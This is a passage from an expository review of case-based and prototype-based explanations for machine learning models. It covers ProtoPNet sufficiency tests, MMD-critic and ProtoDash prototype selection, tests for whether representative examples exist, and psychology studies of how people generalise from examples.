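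A logistic regression can predict one outcome when most of the similar cases had the other. Suppose that young people reoffend more often than average, and so do people with many convictions, but most of the young people with many convictions in the data did not reoffend. The model may still add the two high weights and predict that they will. This happens more often in small groups, where a few unusual outcomes can tip the majority. It can't happen with a *k*-nearest-neighbours classifier that takes a simple majority vote between two outcomes, provided that users see all the neighbours, because the prediction is the majority outcome.

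Dodge treats the contradiction as a failure of the explanation, and the explanation does fail to show how the model reached its prediction. But it also reveals errors that a judge would want to know about before relying on the prediction. People with identical features all get the same prediction, so if only 40% of them had the predicted outcome, the model was wrong about the other 60%.

Dodge also argues that someone deciding whether a system is fit for use needs strong evidence, and he compares case-based explanation to the fallacy of proving a general claim by example. Counterexamples don't settle whether the system is fit either, because even a classifier that is right 99.9% of the time will get some individuals wrong.

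### Leake's four variants

Leake agrees that cases prove nothing. He argues that how much they can explain depends on whether the designer couples the search for cases to the factors the model uses, as a twin system does, and on whether the designer tells the user why the cases are relevant.

| Variant | Search coupled to the model's reasoning | Relevance explained to the user | What it can help establish |
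|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | No | No | Trust in an answer |
| Coupled | Yes | No | Trust in an answer or in the system |
| Explained | No | Yes | Trust in an answer |
| Coupled and explained | Yes | Yes | Trust in an answer or in the system |

Leake defines trust in an answer as confidence that the prediction is right, however the model arrived at it. An accurate past case can give that confidence if similar problems have similar solutions. Trust in the system requires the search for cases to be coupled to the model, since otherwise users learn nothing from the cases about how the model works.

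Explaining why a case is relevant can make matters worse if the search for similar cases isn't tied to how the model decides. For example, the lender's model ignores age, but a search on raw features led the lender to show the 30-year-old applicant case B, a refused applicant of 31 with a lower income. If the lender explains that B is relevant because the two are so close in age, that accurately describes the search, but the applicant will probably conclude that his age counted against him. He might have blamed his income if the lender had shown him B without an explanation.

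The table also makes coupling look all-or-nothing, but a search can reflect the model well for some predictions and badly for others. Designers who claim to have coupled the search to the model should test that claim.

### The privacy of the people in the cases

Showing a case usually means showing someone's record. Dodge imagines a delivery robot that fails to deliver properly to a customer called Alice. Explaining the failure by cases would mean showing her other people's deliveries. He asks whether she should be able to see them, and whether the answer would change if she were a developer. Removing names may not be enough, because a combination of details such as birth date, gender, race and location can identify a person. For example, a colleague might well recognise Claire from her age, her mileage and her accident.

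A count usually reveals less than a record does. But if only one person in the training set matches Iliana, anyone who knows that person's details can learn from the explanation whether he reoffended. The same is true if ten people match and all ten reoffended. A designer could refuse to report on small or unanimous groups, but people with unusual features would then get no explanation. An invented case doesn't copy anyone's record, but it has no real outcome, so it can only illustrate what the model would predict.

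Leake concedes that researchers have paid little attention to privacy, and points out that other styles of explanation have drawbacks too. A list of feature weights, for example, could reveal what a company has learned from its data. This is a fair point about trade secrets, but showing Claire's record does a different harm because it exposes her private information rather than the company's.

Dodge adds the practical constraint that the training data must still be available. A designer can't count on that with a language model trained on a vast amount of text.

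### Networks that decide by comparison

Dodge's exception for models like *k*-nearest neighbours arguably covers a family of image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with parts of training images. Chen and colleagues introduced the first of these, ProtoPNet, in 2019. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) illustrates ProtoPNet's calculation with an invented model that distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins.

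1. A neural network turns the photograph into a grid of vectors, called patches, each of which describes one region of the image. The penguin model has four patches, and real models often have 49.
2. The model compares every patch with every prototype. In these networks, a prototype stands for a part of an image. It is a patch from a training image, such as the beak of a particular royal penguin. The penguin model has five prototypes, and real ones usually start with ten for each class.
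3. The model converts each distance *d* between a patch and a prototype into a similarity score:

$$s=\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\varepsilon}$$

The small constant ε keeps the score finite when the two are identical. If ε is 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2 and a patch at a distance of 1 scores 0.7.

4. For each prototype, the model keeps only the highest score from any patch. This is the prototype's *activation*.
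5. The model multiplies each activation by a weight for each class and adds up the results. The class with the highest total is the prediction.

The table gives the weights and the activations for two different photographs.

| Prototype | Emperor weight | Royal weight | Activation, photograph 1 | Activation, photograph 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
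| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

For photograph 1, the emperor total is 10 + 30 + 7 = 47 and the royal total is 5 + 80 + 30 = 115, so the model predicts a royal penguin. ProtoPNet explains a prediction by showing the prototypes with the highest activations next to the regions of the photograph that matched them.

These comparisons produce the prediction, so showing them is sound in the same way as showing the neighbours in a *k*-nearest-neighbours classifier. They may still not make sense to people. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the interpretability of part-prototype based classifiers*, tested six such networks on photographs of birds, cars, and cats and dogs. They showed online participants two pairs of images at a time, each made up of a prototype and the region the network had matched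 with it. Participants chose the pair whose marked regions they judged conceptually more similar, or answered "both" or "none".

Participants accepted only 40% of ProtoPNet's matches. Across the six networks, acceptance ranged from 32% for ProtoPool to 43% for TesNet. Participants may have rejected some reasonable matches because they saw a better one beside them, but the rates are still low for comparisons meant to be clear without further explanation. In a separate test of the prototypes alone, participants found 95% of TesNet's and 66% of ProtoPNet's acceptable as identifying parts of the subject. With TesNet, then, people could usually see what the prototype was, but not why the network matched the new image to it.

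Davoodi and colleagues also criticised how ProtoPNet marks its matches. It draws a rectangle around the matching region, and the rectangle can include part of a bird even though the network responded to the background. They outlined the active area itself instead, a sensible precaution for anyone who shows these matches to users.

### What makes an explanation sufficient

Another weakness is that two photographs can have the same explanation but opposite predictions if the explanation shows only the prototype with the highest activation. For both photographs 1 and 2, this is the royal beak, with an activation of 8. But the activations for the emperor's beak and neck patch are much higher in photograph 2 than in photograph 1. Photograph 2's emperor total is 60 + 70 + 7 = 137, against 115 for the royal penguin, so the model predicts an emperor, whereas it predicts a royal penguin for photograph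 1.

Soria and colleagues use this example to argue for a stricter standard, which they call an *abductive latent explanation*. It is a set of facts about the model's internal representation of an image that guarantees the prediction, meaning that any image for which those facts hold would get the same prediction. They also look for explanations in which every fact is needed for the guarantee.

The simplest way to build such an explanation is to list the prototypes from highest activation to lowest and stop as soon as the list guarantees the prediction. Each entry fixes one prototype's activation and caps those of the unlisted prototypes, which can't be higher. At each step, the program gives the unlisted prototypes whatever values within that cap would most favour a rival class. If the predicted class still wins, the explanation is complete.

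For photograph 1, the list starts with the royal beak at 8, so every other activation could be anywhere from 0 to 8. If the two emperor prototypes and the black back are all at 8 and the royal crest is at 0, the emperor wins by 216 to 120, so the royal beak alone is not a sufficient explanation. The next entry is the emperor's neck patch at 3, which limits the remaining three prototypes to 3 or less. Even in its best case, the emperor now loses by 81 to 95, so the royal beak and the emperor's neck patch together are a sufficient explanation. The neck patch is evidence for the wrong bird, but including it shows how weak that evidence is, which the original explanation left out.

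Soria and colleagues developed two other methods, which use the distances between individual patches and prototypes. If a patch is at distance 1 from one prototype, and that prototype is at distance 5 from a second, the patch must be at a distance between 4 and 6 from the second. Each distance included in the explanation therefore narrows the possible values of the omitted distances.

They trained a ProtoPNet model on each of seven image datasets, starting with ten prototypes per class, and measured how many prototypes the ordered list needed.

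| Dataset | Prototypes at the start | Average number needed | When the prediction was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 100 | 8.8 | 8.8 | No errors in the sample |
| Cars (Stanford Cars) | 1,960 | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 100 | 41.4 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Cats and dogs (Oxford Pet) | 370 | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| Birds (CUB200) | 2,000 | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
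| Flowers (Oxford Flowers) | 1,020 | 287.7 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 1,000 | 896.6 | 867.6 | 940.8 |

Explanations often show the top ten prototypes, but the average number needed was more than ten on every dataset except the digits. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all of ProtoPNet's original explanations are misleading for these models. The averages alone don't establish this, because the average for correctly classified cars was only 12.3, and a fair number of those photographs may have needed ten or fewer.

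Their standard is also very strict. The guarantee covers every combination of activations that the explanation allows, including some that no photograph could produce, such as a bird with the complete features of two species. Davoodi and colleagues used a weaker test, keeping only the top prototypes for each bird photograph and checking whether the prediction stayed the same. ProtoPNet could usually reach the same decision with relatively few prototypes. ProtoPool did so only 12% of the time with its top 10, and 39% with its top 100 out of 202. Ten prototypes therefore explain ProtoPool's decisions poorly by either standard.

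Soria and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation with 239 prototypes is arguably too long for people to interpret. A long explanation may still be a useful warning that the prediction is wrong, since wrong predictions needed longer explanations than right ones in every dataset where the model made errors. Designers can also choose networks that need fewer prototypes. *Beyond $L_2$* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up paper, extended the method to other prototype networks. One of these, PIP-Net, needed 103 prototypes on average for the flower photographs, compared with 199 for ProtoPNet, but was about two percentage points less accurate. For the bird photographs it needed only 18 on average, though the number varied widely from one photograph to another.

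PIP-Net needs to list fewer prototypes to explain a prediction because most of its weights are zero and none are negative. Only a few prototypes have a weight for the predicted class, so listing them gives that class's score exactly. Every activation is at most 1, which limits how much the unlisted prototypes can add to another class's score.

### Two checks for a reviewer

A reviewer can begin by checking whether the cases agree with the prediction. For each of a few hundred test cases, the reviewer can retrieve exactly the cases users would see and calculate the share whose recorded outcome matches the prediction. The reviewer can then count how often that share is below half, as it was for 16% of the recidivism data, and how often it is close to half. Finally, the reviewer can repeat the calculation using the model's own predictions for the retrieved cases instead of their recorded outcomes.

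Comparing the two results helps locate the fault. If the model's predictions for the retrieved cases often differ from the prediction being explained, the similarity measure groups people whom the model treats differently, and the designer should change it. If those predictions agree but the recorded outcomes don't, the measure may be fine, and either the model fits that part of the data badly or the outcomes are largely due to chance. Neither result means anything if the program only retrieves cases with the predicted outcome, because it will then always score 100% on recorded outcomes, and users won't see the contradictory cases they most need to see.

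The other check is to change the cases and see whether the output changes. With a *k*-nearest-neighbours classifier that has two possible outcomes, reversing the outcomes of all the neighbours reverses the majority vote. With a prototype network, the reviewer can switch off every prototype that the user doesn't see, as Davoodi and colleagues did, or apply the stricter test for sufficiency. With any other model, the reviewer can remove the cases from the training data or reverse their outcomes, retrain the model, and compare the effect with that of making the same change to an equal number of randomly chosen cases.

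Iliana's explanation would probably fail. If a reviewer reversed the outcomes of her ten matches, the explanation would change from 60% to 40%. But the logistic regression would be retrained on thousands of cases, with only ten changed, so its prediction would probably stay the same unless she was already close to the boundary. The court could still show her the ten people as a comparison, but it shouldn't tell her that the prediction was based on them.

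## Choosing representative examples, and telling when none exist

An auditor who wants to know what sort of drivers an insurer refuses can't read 5,000 records, but could read ten chosen to represent them. The general task is to choose *m* cases to stand for all *n* in a dataset or class, where *m* is small enough for a person to read. Selection methods return *m* cases even when no small set describes the data well, so a designer also needs a way to tell whether the result is representative.

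### Medoids

The simplest method, *k*-medoids, chooses the set *S* of *m* cases that minimises the average distance from each case to the nearest chosen one:

$$R(m)=\min_{|S|=m}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{j\in S}d(x_i,x_j)$$

The chosen cases are the *medoids*, and the residual *R* is the average distance from each case to its nearest medoid. Suppose six drivers have held a licence for 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 years. With one medoid, the best choice is 1.1 or 4.9, and the residual is 2.0 years. With two, the best choice is 1.0 and 5.0, and the residual is 0.07 years.

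Trying every set is impractical for real data, since there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 cases from 1,000. Programs usually start with a reasonable set and swap cases in and out until the residual stops falling.

A medoid is always a real case. The better-known *k*-means method uses averages instead, and the six drivers' average of 3.0 years describes none of them.

### Covering a class

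A *k*-medoids program that works on refused drivers alone may choose one who looks just like many accepted drivers. Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype selection for interpretable classification*, take the other classes into account. They draw a ball of fixed radius ε around each possible prototype and say that the prototype covers every case inside it. A good set of prototypes covers as many cases of its own class as possible, covers few cases of other classes, and is small. The program therefore minimises

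$$\text{cases left uncovered}+\text{wrong coverings}+\lambda\times\text{number of prototypes}$$

where λ is the cost of adding a prototype. Finding the exact minimum is impractical for large datasets, so Bien and Tibshirani prefer a greedy program, which makes the best available addition at each step. If the ball around a refused driver contains 12 refused drivers whom no prototype covers yet and 3 accepted ones, adding him gains 12 − 3 − λ. The program stops when no addition has a positive gain.

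The program was tested on 7,291 images of handwritten digits. At the radius that gave the fewest errors on new images, it kept as examples 7 of the 1,005 ones, 101 of the 645 sevens and 661 of the 731 twos. People write a 1 in much the same way, so a few examples can represent nearly all the ones, but at that radius almost every 2 had to be kept as its own example.

The radius matters as much as the handwriting, though. Bien and Tibshirani tuned it for accuracy. With a different radius, the same program summarised all ten digits in about 100 images. Whether the twos have representative examples therefore depends on how much difference a user will tolerate between two images.

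### Matching the whole dataset

*Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) compares the prototypes as a group with the whole dataset. Its method, MMD-critic, needs a *kernel*, a function *k* that scores how similar two cases are. A common one is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ*d*²), where *d* is the distance between the cases and γ sets how quickly the score falls as *d* grows. If γ is 1, two drivers whose experience differs by 0.1 years score 0.99, and two whose experience differs by 4 years score almost 0.

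The method minimises the squared *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) between the *n* cases and the *m* prototypes in *S*:

$$\text{MMD}^2=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j=1}^{n}k(x_i,x_j)-\frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\in S}k(x_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j\in S}k(x_i,x_j)$$

The first term measures how similar the cases are to one another and stays the same whichever prototypes the program picks. The middle term is *relevance*, which is high when the prototypes resemble many cases. The last term is *redundancy*, which is high when the prototypes resemble each other. Minimising the discrepancy therefore means maximising relevance minus redundancy. The results for the six drivers, with γ = 1, are as follows.

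| Prototypes | Relevance | Redundancy | Squared MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| 1.0 and 1.1 | 0.988 | 0.995 | 0.500 |
| 1.0 and 5.0 | 0.993 | 0.500 | less than 0.001 |
| 1.0, 1.1 and 5.0 | 0.990 | 0.553 | 0.057 |

If 1.0 is the first prototype, adding 1.1 does not reduce the discrepancy, because the two drivers are nearly identical. Adding 5.0 instead removes almost all of it. A third prototype then increases the discrepancy, because every prototype counts equally and two thirds of them now come from a group that contains half of the drivers.

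MMD-critic also builds its set greedily. Greedy selection is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score if the score meets three conditions. It must be zero for the empty set, never fall as the set grows, and be *submodular*, meaning that a case adds no more to a large set than to a smaller set within it. Relevance minus redundancy fails the second condition for the six drivers, because it drops from 0.493 to 0.437 when 1.1 joins 1.0 and 5.0.

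In slides that present the paper under the same title, Jitkrittum (2017) lists the conditions on the kernel that are meant to secure the guarantee:

- No similarity is negative.
- Every case has the same similarity to itself, *k*\*.
- That similarity is greater than the sum of the case's similarities to all the others.
- No two different cases have a similarity above *k*\*/(*n*³ + 2*n*² − 2*n* − 3).

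With a Gaussian kernel, the last limit is 1/273 for six cases and about one in a billion for 1,000. A designer can always meet it by raising γ, but the kernel then gives drivers with 0.9 and 1.0 years of experience a similarity near zero, and no case can represent another. Jitkrittum asks in the slides what happens when *n* is very large. It seems that no useful kernel would meet the limit.

The conditions also don't guarantee that adding the first prototype raises the score. Six cases with no similarity to one another meet every condition, yet one prototype scores 2/6 − 1, or −0.67, below the empty set's 0. A designer therefore shouldn't quote the 63% guarantee as if it applied, but greedy selection still works well. It finds 1.0 and 5.0 for the six drivers, and on handwritten digits its prototypes classified new images about as well as, or better than, those from *k*-medoids and set cover.

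### Choosing criticisms

Kim and colleagues argue that prototypes alone are rarely enough to convey a complex dataset. Their program finds criticisms with the *witness function*, which compares how similar a case is, on average, to the data and to the prototypes:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}k(x,x_i)-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j\in S}k(x,x_j)$$

The witness function is positive where the prototypes under-represent the data and negative where they over-represent it. Suppose a seventh driver has 9 years of experience, and the prototypes are still 1.0 and 5.0. The witness function is 0.143 for her and about −0.07 for the four other drivers who are not prototypes, so she is the obvious criticism.

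Ranking cases by the size of *f* alone could produce ten near-copies of the same criticism. The program therefore chooses the set *C* that maximises

$$\sum_{x\in C}|f(x)|+\log\det K_C$$

where *K*<sub>C</sub> is the table of similarities between the criticisms. For two criticisms with similarity *s*, the determinant is 1 − *s*². If they have nothing in common, its logarithm is 0. If they are drivers 0.1 years apart, it is −3.9, a heavy penalty considering that |*f*| can't exceed 1 with a Gaussian kernel.

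A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, objected that this looked like a way of finding outliers and that Kim and colleagues had not compared it with existing ones. The criticism about the missing comparison is fair, but the witness function differs from a search for isolated cases because it ranks a group that the prototypes missed above a lone outlier. In a dataset of 1,000, a lone case far from everything has a witness value of 0.001, while each member of a tight, missed group of 30 has a value of about 0.03. The dog photographs that Jitkrittum reproduces from the paper include some criticisms of this sort. Two show dogs in costumes, which are unusual for the breed but may be quite common among pictures of dogs.

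### How much each prototype stands for

*ProtoDash* (Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi, 2017) extends MMD-critic by giving each prototype a weight that indicates how much of the data it represents. If 90 drivers have about 1 year of experience and 10 have about 5, the prototypes for the two groups get weights of roughly 0.9 and 0.1. Without weights, an auditor who sees ten prototypes may assume that each describes a tenth of the refused drivers.

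ProtoDash starts with the case that has the highest average similarity to the data. It then calculates, for every remaining case *x*,

$$g(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}k(x,x_i)-\sum_{j\in S}w_j\,k(x,x_j)$$

and adds the case with the largest value, before refitting all the weights so that none is negative. This is the witness function with fitted weights in place of equal ones, so each new prototype is the case that the existing prototypes under-represent most. For the original six drivers, the program picks 1.0 with a weight of 0.497. The value of *g* is then 0.497 for 5.0 and only 0.00007 for 1.1, so it picks 5.0. No other driver has a value above 0.0001 after that. A designer can tell the program to stop when the improvement becomes negligible, instead of fixing *m* in advance.

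The weights also solve the problem of the third prototype, because an unneeded prototype can get a weight near zero. ProtoDash works with any symmetric positive definite kernel, including the Gaussian, but the fraction it guarantees is below 63%, depends on the data, and can be close to zero when the data contain near-duplicates. ProtoDash can also choose prototypes from one dataset to represent another, so an insurer could choose past customers who represent this year's applicants.

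In *Uniform Prototype Selection via Partial Optimal Transport with Submodular Guarantees*, Chanda, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) argue against giving prototypes unequal weights when people have to read the result, because such weights are hard to interpret and minority classes typically receive low ones. In their method, each of the *m* prototypes must represent exactly 1/*m* of the data, though a case can be split between prototypes. The program looks for the prototypes that minimise the total distance between the cases and the prototypes they are assigned to. They report better representation of minority classes with no loss of accuracy on the majority.

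Equal shares suit the 100 drivers well when there are ten prototypes, because nine come from the large group and one from the small group, and the auditor can find the proportions by counting them. Equal shares can't represent a 90:10 split with only two prototypes. For a short list, it is probably better to keep the weights and print them as counts, such as "stands for about 4,500 of the 5,000 refused drivers".

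### A test for representative examples

A dataset has representative examples if a set of cases small enough for the user to read differs from the full data by an amount the user can ignore. Both limits, the number of cases and the size of the difference, must come from outside the data. Similarly, *Understanding collections of related datasets using dependent MMD coresets* defines a *coreset* as a set that matches a dataset to within a chosen tolerance.

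A designer can test for them by plotting the residual for *m* = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and looking for a sharp drop. The table compares the six drivers with another six, whose experience is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 years.

| Medoids | Residual, two groups | Residual, evenly spaced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |

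In the data with two groups, the second medoid removes 97% of the residual and later ones remove almost nothing more, so the plot clearly shows that two drivers are enough. In the evenly spaced data, the residual keeps falling until every driver is a medoid, and no number of medoids stands out.

The residual for evenly spaced drivers still falls by more than half with the second medoid, which someone hoping for a sharp drop could mistake for one. For comparison, six drivers spaced evenly between 0.9 and 5.1 years would have residuals of 1.26, 0.56 and 0.42 with one, two and three medoids. The grouped drivers' residual with two medoids is about an eighth of the 0.56. For data with several features, the designer can generate artificial cases by drawing each feature at random from its range, then plot the residual curves for the real and artificial data together.

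Representative examples can exist even without a drop. If a year of experience makes no difference to the insurer, the drivers with 1 and 4 years represent the evenly spaced group well enough. A drop may not be enough either, because the data can fall into clear groups that are each too varied for one case to describe. The drop shows only whether the data have natural groups, so we still need the tolerance to judge whether the examples are good enough.

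The designer should compute the residual on cases that were not used to select the prototypes, because a prototype is at distance 0 from itself. The designer should also report the share of cases beyond the tolerance, because the average distance can be small even when a minority of cases are far from every prototype.

With set cover, the number of cases that each new prototype covers plays the same role as the residual. On the handwritten digits, Bien and Tibshirani's first prototype, a 1, covered 986 of the 1s. After 458 prototypes, the program added another 2,914 that each covered only itself. A summary of the digits should include at most the first 458, because the rest are exceptions.

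Researchers often judge prototypes instead by how accurately they classify new cases, with each case given the class of its nearest prototype. High accuracy doesn't mean that the prototypes are representative. On a heart disease dataset, four prototypes chosen by Bien and Tibshirani's method gave a lower error rate than all 180 training cases (13.3% against 23.3%). Four patients may be enough to separate two diagnoses but still show little of how varied the patients are. It is more informative when a method fails to reduce the training cases to a small set of prototypes, as when the same method kept all 352 training cases in a dataset of vowel sounds with eleven classes.

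### What else decides the answer

The choice of kernel alone can determine whether the data have representative examples. With the evenly spaced drivers and γ at 0.01, drivers five years apart have a similarity of 0.78, and a single prototype at 2 years leaves a squared discrepancy of 0.007. With γ at 100, drivers one year apart have a similarity of almost zero, and the squared discrepancy is 0.83 with one prototype, 0.33 with two and 0.17 with three. A designer therefore learns nothing about the drivers by adjusting γ until the plot looks good. It is better to set γ from the tolerance, before choosing any prototypes. The same goes for the choice between raw features and a network's activations.

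Representative examples are much less likely to exist when the data have many weakly related features. Suppose an insurer asks customers ten yes-or-no questions, and the answers are unrelated and evenly split. All 1,024 possible profiles are then equally common. A single prototype differs from a customer on 5 answers on average. Adding a second prototype with the opposite answers reduces the average difference from the nearest prototype only to 3.8. At least 94 prototypes would be needed to bring every profile within one answer of a prototype, because each covers only its own profile and the ten that differ from it by one answer. With 20 questions, at least 49,933 would be needed. If the answers nearly always went together, two prototypes would be enough. Most real data fall between these extremes, so the number of features is a poor guide to how many prototypes a designer needs.

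Bien and Tibshirani note that requiring prototypes to be real cases is especially limiting when the data have many features, because there may be no case near the middle of a group. Allowing averages as prototypes helps, but the user then sees an average instead of a real case.

The answer also depends on whether the examples have to represent the data or the model. The lender's model, for example, ignores age. If its applicants are of all ages but have incomes of either about 40,000 or about 51,000, two cases represent everything the model uses. But they represent the applicants badly, and an auditor who saw a 31-year-old and a 60-year-old might think that the model had sorted people by age. Examples can also represent the data well but the model badly, if the data form two clear groups that the model treats alike.

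Poché and colleagues describe M-PEER, a method for regression that uses both the training data and the model's output to choose prototypes that represent the model. They suggest running the model on the prototypes and criticisms to look for weaknesses. *TraNCE* (2025) uses MMD-critic to choose image regions that illustrate the concepts a network has learned. *Alike Parts* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2026) adds a term to the selection that favours prototypes for which different features mattered to the model. It also highlights the important features that a new case shares with its nearest prototype, so the auditor could see that income mattered and age did not. On six datasets, predictions from these prototypes agreed with the model at least as well as predictions from prototypes chosen without the added term.

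### Prototypes and criticisms of a random forest

*Case-based Explainability for Random Forest* (Yampolsky, Desai and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the choice of distance matters on real data. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees. How often the trees sort two cases into the same final group is a natural measure of similarity, and the researchers used a refined version of it. They selected prototypes with *k*-medoids, then chose the cases with the highest witness values as criticisms.

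They used F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, to score how well the prototypes classified new cases. They also calculated an *outlier score*, which is high when a case has few close neighbours in its own class.

| Dataset | F1, Euclidean distance | F1, forest's similarity | Outlier score, prototypes | Outlier score, criticisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.64 | 0.75 | 19 | 94 |
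| Blood alcohol | 0.91 | 0.93 | 14 | 124 |
| German credit | 0.55 | 0.68 | 64 | 316 |
| Handwritten 4s and 9s | 0.98 | 0.99 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Investment funds | 0.33 | 0.55 | 40 | 5,105 |

The prototypes' low outlier scores are partly built in, because *k*-medoids picks central cases and the score measures how central a case is. The witness function ranks a missed group above a lone outlier, so the criticisms' high scores suggest that the prototypes had mostly missed scattered individuals. The NeurIPS reviewer's suspicion was therefore at least partly right in practice.

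The handwritten digits are a case where representative examples exist. In one run, a single 4 and a single 9 were enough for almost perfect classification, and the criticisms were hardly more isolated than the prototypes. Yampolsky and colleagues suggest that criticisms may be unnecessary in this case.

In the investment fund data, three prototypes summarise the market poorly, even though they look representative on a two-dimensional map. The map shows each prototype in the middle of a large cluster, with one cluster for each category of fund. But the nearest prototype often gives the wrong category (F1 is 0.55), and the criticisms are extremely isolated.

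### When no small set will do

If the residual stays above the tolerance at every *m* small enough to read, the designer can try smaller groups. For example, refused drivers under 25 may have representative examples even if refused drivers as a whole do not. The auditor can then read a few cases for each group that passes the test. Nearest neighbours can still help explain a single prediction, because they only have to resemble one person.

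The designer can also describe the group instead of showing examples from it. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) mentions a method by Connor Lawless and Oktay Günlük that describes each cluster by a region with a few straight boundaries. For the evenly spaced drivers, "between 0 and 5 years of experience" is shorter than any list of medoids and true of all six. If the designer does show examples, the label should include the number of refused drivers who are unlike any of the examples.

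## How people over-generalise from the cases they see

Readers can draw a false conclusion from the cases in an explanation even when those cases resemble the person in question, reflect the model and represent the data well. A reader sees only a few cases and has to work out how the model treats everyone else. Sarah, for example, has to guess from Claire's record how the insurer treats other drivers in their late thirties, and she can't tell from it which of them the comparison applies to. Psychologists have studied this kind of guess for decades, mostly by teaching people invented categories in a laboratory.

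### Forming an average of the cases

Two families of theory describe how people use examples to judge something new. According to *prototype models*, people average the examples in each category and compare the new item with that average, called a prototype, which need not match any real case. According to *exemplar models*, people remember the individual examples and compare the new item with all of them. Zubek and Kuncheva (2018), in *Learning from Exemplars and Prototypes in Machine Learning and Psychology*, note that the two differ mathematically only in how many points represent a category.

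In *Successful generalization of conceptual knowledge after training to remember specific events*, Houser, Resnick and Zeithamova (2024) tested which kind of model fits people who are trying to remember individual cases. They showed 71 students eight cartoon animals, each against its own background, and asked them to remember which background went with which animal. The animals varied in eight features, such as tail shape, each with two forms. The researchers didn't tell the students that the animals belonged to two categories, one always shown in forests and the other always in mountains. Each category had a prototype that the students never saw in training. The two prototypes differed in all eight features, and each of the eight animals differed from its own prototype in two.

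After 200 training trials, the students chose the right background 64% of the time. In a surprise test, they guessed whether animals lived in forests or mountains. They were right about 68% of the time for the animals they had studied and 60% of the time for new ones, where random guessing would give 50%. They did even better on the two prototypes, which they had never seen before the test.

That last result seems to show that the students had formed an average, but an exemplar model predicts it too. Both models calculate the similarity of two animals as

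$$s(x,y)=\exp\Big(-c\sum_f w_f\,|x_f-y_f|\Big)$$

where *w* is the attention a person pays to each feature and *c* sets how quickly similarity falls as features differ. The prototype model calculates one similarity for each category, and the exemplar model adds up the similarities to all four studied animals. In both, the probability of answering "forest" is the forest similarity divided by the total for forest and mountains.

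Suppose every differing feature halves the similarity, and a studied animal differs from each of the other seven in four features, as most pairs did. The models then predict these probabilities of a correct answer:

| Animal | Prototype model | Exemplar model |
|---|---|---|
| Studied in training | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Prototype, never seen in training | 0.996 | 0.94 |

Houser and colleagues therefore fitted both models to each student's full set of answers. The prototype model fitted best for 41 of the 71 students and the exemplar model for 14. The two models fitted one student about equally well, and neither fitted the other 15 reliably better than random guessing.

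A second experiment, with 135 students, compared memorising backgrounds with learning the categories directly from feedback. The two groups were right 72% and 75% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So people may pick up a general pattern almost as well when trying to remember individual cases as when looking for the pattern.

Houser and colleagues chose a set of categories that was already known to encourage people to form averages, so the study doesn't show that people usually do. Many earlier experiments favoured exemplar models, but critics replied that the categories in those experiments were too small and artificial. One design, used more than 30 times, had nine training examples described by four yes-or-no features.

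Someone who does form an average mainly loses information about how much the cases vary. Zubek and Kuncheva give the example of a ball-shaped object halfway in size between a typical basketball and a typical watermelon. The object is more likely to be a watermelon, because watermelons vary more in size, but a person who remembered only the two averages couldn't know that. An auditor who reads ten records of refused drivers may likewise remember a typical refused driver and forget how much the ten differed.

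### Looking for a rule behind the cases

A case-based explanation leaves readers to work out why the cases had the outcomes they did. In *The Hazards of Explanation*, Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013) found that trying to explain examples can make people worse at learning from them.

In the first experiment, 240 people learned to sort ten vehicles into two invented categories, Dax and Kez. Each vehicle had a unique colour, three irrelevant features and one feature that suited it to a cold or a warm climate, such as heavy insulation or use on safaris. People could memorise the ten colours or notice that a Dax was a vehicle for cold climates. The climate pattern always held for half of the participants, but for the other half it failed for two vehicles in every round of ten. These two exceptions changed at random from round to round, so the second group could rely only on the colours.

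Participants guessed each vehicle's category, saw the right answer and studied the vehicle for seven seconds. While studying it, some had to explain why it might belong to its category, and the others said aloud whatever they were thinking. They continued until they had sorted all ten correctly or completed 15 rounds. When the pattern was misleading, 52% of the explainers never sorted all ten correctly, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. When the pattern was reliable, the explainers learned a little faster, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16). In both conditions, explainers later made fewer errors about the climate features and more errors about the colours.

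The second experiment used people instead of vehicles. The 164 participants learned which of ten people often gave to charity and which rarely did. A name and a picture identified each person, and age and personality also predicted giving. These two patterns either held for everyone or each failed for two people. Asking participants to explain might itself suggest that there is a pattern, so the researchers told the comparison group that they would have to explain each person's behaviour later.

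Explaining made no significant difference when the patterns held for everyone. When the patterns had exceptions, explainers made more errors, by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.54). The increase was significant for the exceptions but not for the people who fitted the patterns, although the difference between these two effects was not quite significant (p = 0.054). Explainers were still making more errors on the exceptions in the fifth and final round.

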